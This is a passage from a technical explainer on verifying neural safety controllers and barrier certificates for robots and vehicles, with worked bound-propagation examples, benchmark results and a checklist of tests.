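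A single threshold can remove many safe states unnecessarily when the errors are local. Lin and Bansal deliberately cut the car's training from 100,000 steps to 8,000, which raised δ to 0.373. Most of the errors were near one heading, but the higher threshold removed safe states at every heading. They then trained a second network to predict how badly each state would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by this prediction and corrected each group separately. The recovered safe set grew by 35%.

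### What 0.1% of the volume can contain

The sampling guarantee limits the fraction of the safe set's volume from which the controller can fail, but in high dimensions most of that volume may lie far from the states the agent usually visits. For ten carts, the states with a safety value of at least 0.37 make up (0.63)¹⁵ of the safe set, or just under 0.1%. All ten carts have plenty of room in these states, and an agent might spend most of its time in them. A controller could fail from all of them and still satisfy the guarantee with ε = 0.001.

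Such a complete failure in the middle of the safe set is unlikely, but the calculation shows why the distribution matters. The user can add a second test that starts from states the policy visits, and repeat it after further training.

The corrected set also depends on the simulator and the horizon. Lin and Bansal assume no disturbance and leave the worst-case version for future work. If the agent uses a different controller from the simulated one, such as one that corrects the task policy's actions only near the border, the simulated runs don't match its behaviour.

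### Bounding a network over a box of states

A proof for every state has to cover infinitely many states. Verification programs do this by calculating bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in a box of states, defined by a range for each coordinate.

A network with two units is enough to show how this works. The ReLU function r(x) = max{0, x} turns negative inputs into 0. The network

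N(p) = 1 − r(p) − r(−p)

reproduces the cart's margin, 1 − |p|. Suppose the user wants to prove that N is positive for every p between −0.6 and 0.6. Each of the two units has an output between 0 and 0.6, so simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.4. The two units can never reach 0.6 together, but interval arithmetic discards this connection.

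Splitting the box at 0 solves the problem. In each half, one of the units is always 0, and the lower bound becomes 0.4. Linear bound propagation gets the same bound without a split by bounding each unit from above with a straight line. On this box, r(p) is at most 0.5p + 0.3 and r(−p) is at most −0.5p + 0.3. When the program adds the lines, p cancels and the lower bound is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

A barrier function requires more than a bound on the output. Here B(s) is at least 0 in the states labelled safe, the opposite of KBSE's convention. The program has to prove that B is negative wherever the constraint fails, and that in every state with B(s) ≥ 0 some action satisfies

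∇B·F(s, a) + αB(s) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. It therefore needs bounds on the slopes of the network and on the dynamics, and multiplying bounds together makes them looser.

For each box, the program either proves that the conditions hold, finds a state that violates them, or gets no clear result. In the last case, it splits the box and tries again. Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. Splitting only the unresolved boxes saves work, but the number of boxes along the border of the safe set still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

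### How large a neural barrier can be

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to the slopes of the network. The method divides the state space into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and splits inconclusive ones along their longest edge. The benchmarks include a cart with a pole, which has four state dimensions. On a modest graphics card, verifying five of the six networks took less than two and a half minutes each. The sixth took 36 minutes and needed about 3 million regions.

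The new method verified two networks in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks and timed out on two others.

In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) avoid loose bounds. Their program checks only the linear regions of a ReLU network that the border of the safe set crosses, testing in each that the dynamics never point out of the set. It can prove that a barrier is valid or invalid, and seven of the 24 networks they tested were invalid.

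The number of linear regions can double with every added unit, so the exact method is limited to small networks. If the published running times are in seconds, checking a network with two layers of 12 units took 55 seconds for a four-dimensional system and 8.6 hours for a six-dimensional one. Dimension accounts for only part of the difference, because the six-dimensional system was also nonlinear, while the four-dimensional one was linear.

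Other tools have similar limits. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) reports that FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural barriers and verifies them with a solver, took an average of 1.27 seconds in two dimensions and 4.07 seconds in three. The paper's own method, in which a language model proposes the barrier functions, averaged 3.98 seconds in five dimensions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds verification into training. Its training loss applies to whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of exactly zero proves the barrier valid.

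The results for the largest systems rely on a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. It also requires that any state larger than an unsafe one be unsafe too. In a traffic network, for instance, adding cars to a jam does not clear it.

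The cart's dynamics are also monotone. If only the right-hand end of the track were dangerous, one safe run from (0.5, 0.9) with an acceleration of −1 would prove that every state with a lower position and velocity is safe, so checking the upper corner of a box would be enough to verify the whole box. This check is not enough for the real cart, which can also run off the left-hand end.

The number of simulations Alavi and colleagues need grows linearly with the dimension, under some conditions on how the boxes divide the space. They verified a traffic network with 1,000 state dimensions and a network of oscillators with 13,659, where other methods did not converge or ran out of memory. They point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But bounds from such an embedding can be too loose to prove anything, so the result does not carry over directly to a humanoid.

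### Verifying a policy for a fixed number of steps

A barrier function proves safety for all future steps, whereas Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, aim to prove it for the next K steps. They represent the dynamics with a neural network, so they can chain K copies of the policy and the dynamics and calculate a box that contains every state the agent can reach in those steps.

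These boxes tend to grow with each step. Suppose a policy brakes at a = −v and the velocity lies between 0 and 1. After 0.1 time units the velocity is 0.9v, so the true range is 0.9 wide. A program that bounds v and a separately gets a next velocity between −0.1 and 1, a range 1.1 wide. With no limit on acceleration, the calculated range after 50 steps is 117 wide, while the true range is 0.005 wide.

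Wu and colleagues therefore train the policy to be easy to verify. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program divides the starting region into boxes, mainly along the coordinates that appear in the constraints.
2. It trains the policy on reward and adds a penalty wherever the calculated boxes overlap the unsafe region.
3. It begins with one step and lengthens the horizon, keeping the boxes that came close to a violation in a buffer so that later training does not undo earlier progress.
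4. It groups the starting states it still cannot verify by the type of violation and trains a separate policy for each group, until every starting state has a verified policy.

The program also works in segments to save memory, using the calculated box at the end of one segment as the start of the next. At run time, the agent looks up the policy assigned to its starting state. One to four policies were enough for each of the first four systems in the table. The new method verified 100% of the starting region in every case.

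| System | State dimensions | Steps verified | Share that six other methods verified for as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 88.5 to 99.8% |
| Vehicle among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 72.0 to 82.6% |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 0 to 60.4% |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 0 to 57.1% |
| Full quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 0 to 41.1% |

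A policy with a low verified share may still be safe. Among moving obstacles, one of the other planar quadrotor policies stayed safe from 99.7% of the sampled starting states, but the program could not verify any of that policy's starting region. The calculated boxes may have been too large.

Verification clearly reduced the return in lane following, where the verified method averaged 214 and the other methods earned 326 to 383. Returns on the other systems were roughly comparable.

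The proof for the full quadrotor covers 15 steps of a 500-step episode, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is weaker than a proof of permanent safety. They also simulated complete episodes from 10 million starting states and saw no failures. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that the probability of failure over a whole episode is at most 3 in 10 million, for starting states drawn the same way.

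Both the proof and the simulations use the learned dynamics network, so they apply to the real vehicle only to the extent that the network is accurate. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) work on tighter bounds for policies combined with nonlinear dynamics. Their program preserves the connections between time steps and can split either a range of states or the behaviour of a single network unit. They still call scalability the central obstacle.

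### A checklist

No single test covers every kind of error, so a user should combine several. The checks should continue after deployment, because the environment can change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) studies this case, simulating the change by adding noise to one state coordinate from step 100 onward. "Anytime-valid" means the limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks the results.

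| Test | Error it can miss |
|---|---|
| Compare the network with a grid solver on a smaller version of the problem | Errors that appear only in the full system |
| Simulate from random states in the labelled set | Failures concentrated in a tiny part of the volume, even if the agent often goes there |
| Simulate from states the policy visits | Failures in states that the agent reaches only after a disturbance or further training |
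| Simulate from states just inside the border | Errors deep inside the set |
| Correct the threshold by sampling | The lost states that remain within the permitted share, and failures after the horizon |
| Verify the policy for K steps | Failures after step K |
| Verify a barrier function over all boxes | Differences between the model and the real system |
| Run trials on the real robot | Failures rarer than about 3 in n trials, and conditions that the trials did not include |
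| Monitor the barrier function during operation | A sudden failure before the monitor has enough data to raise an alarm |
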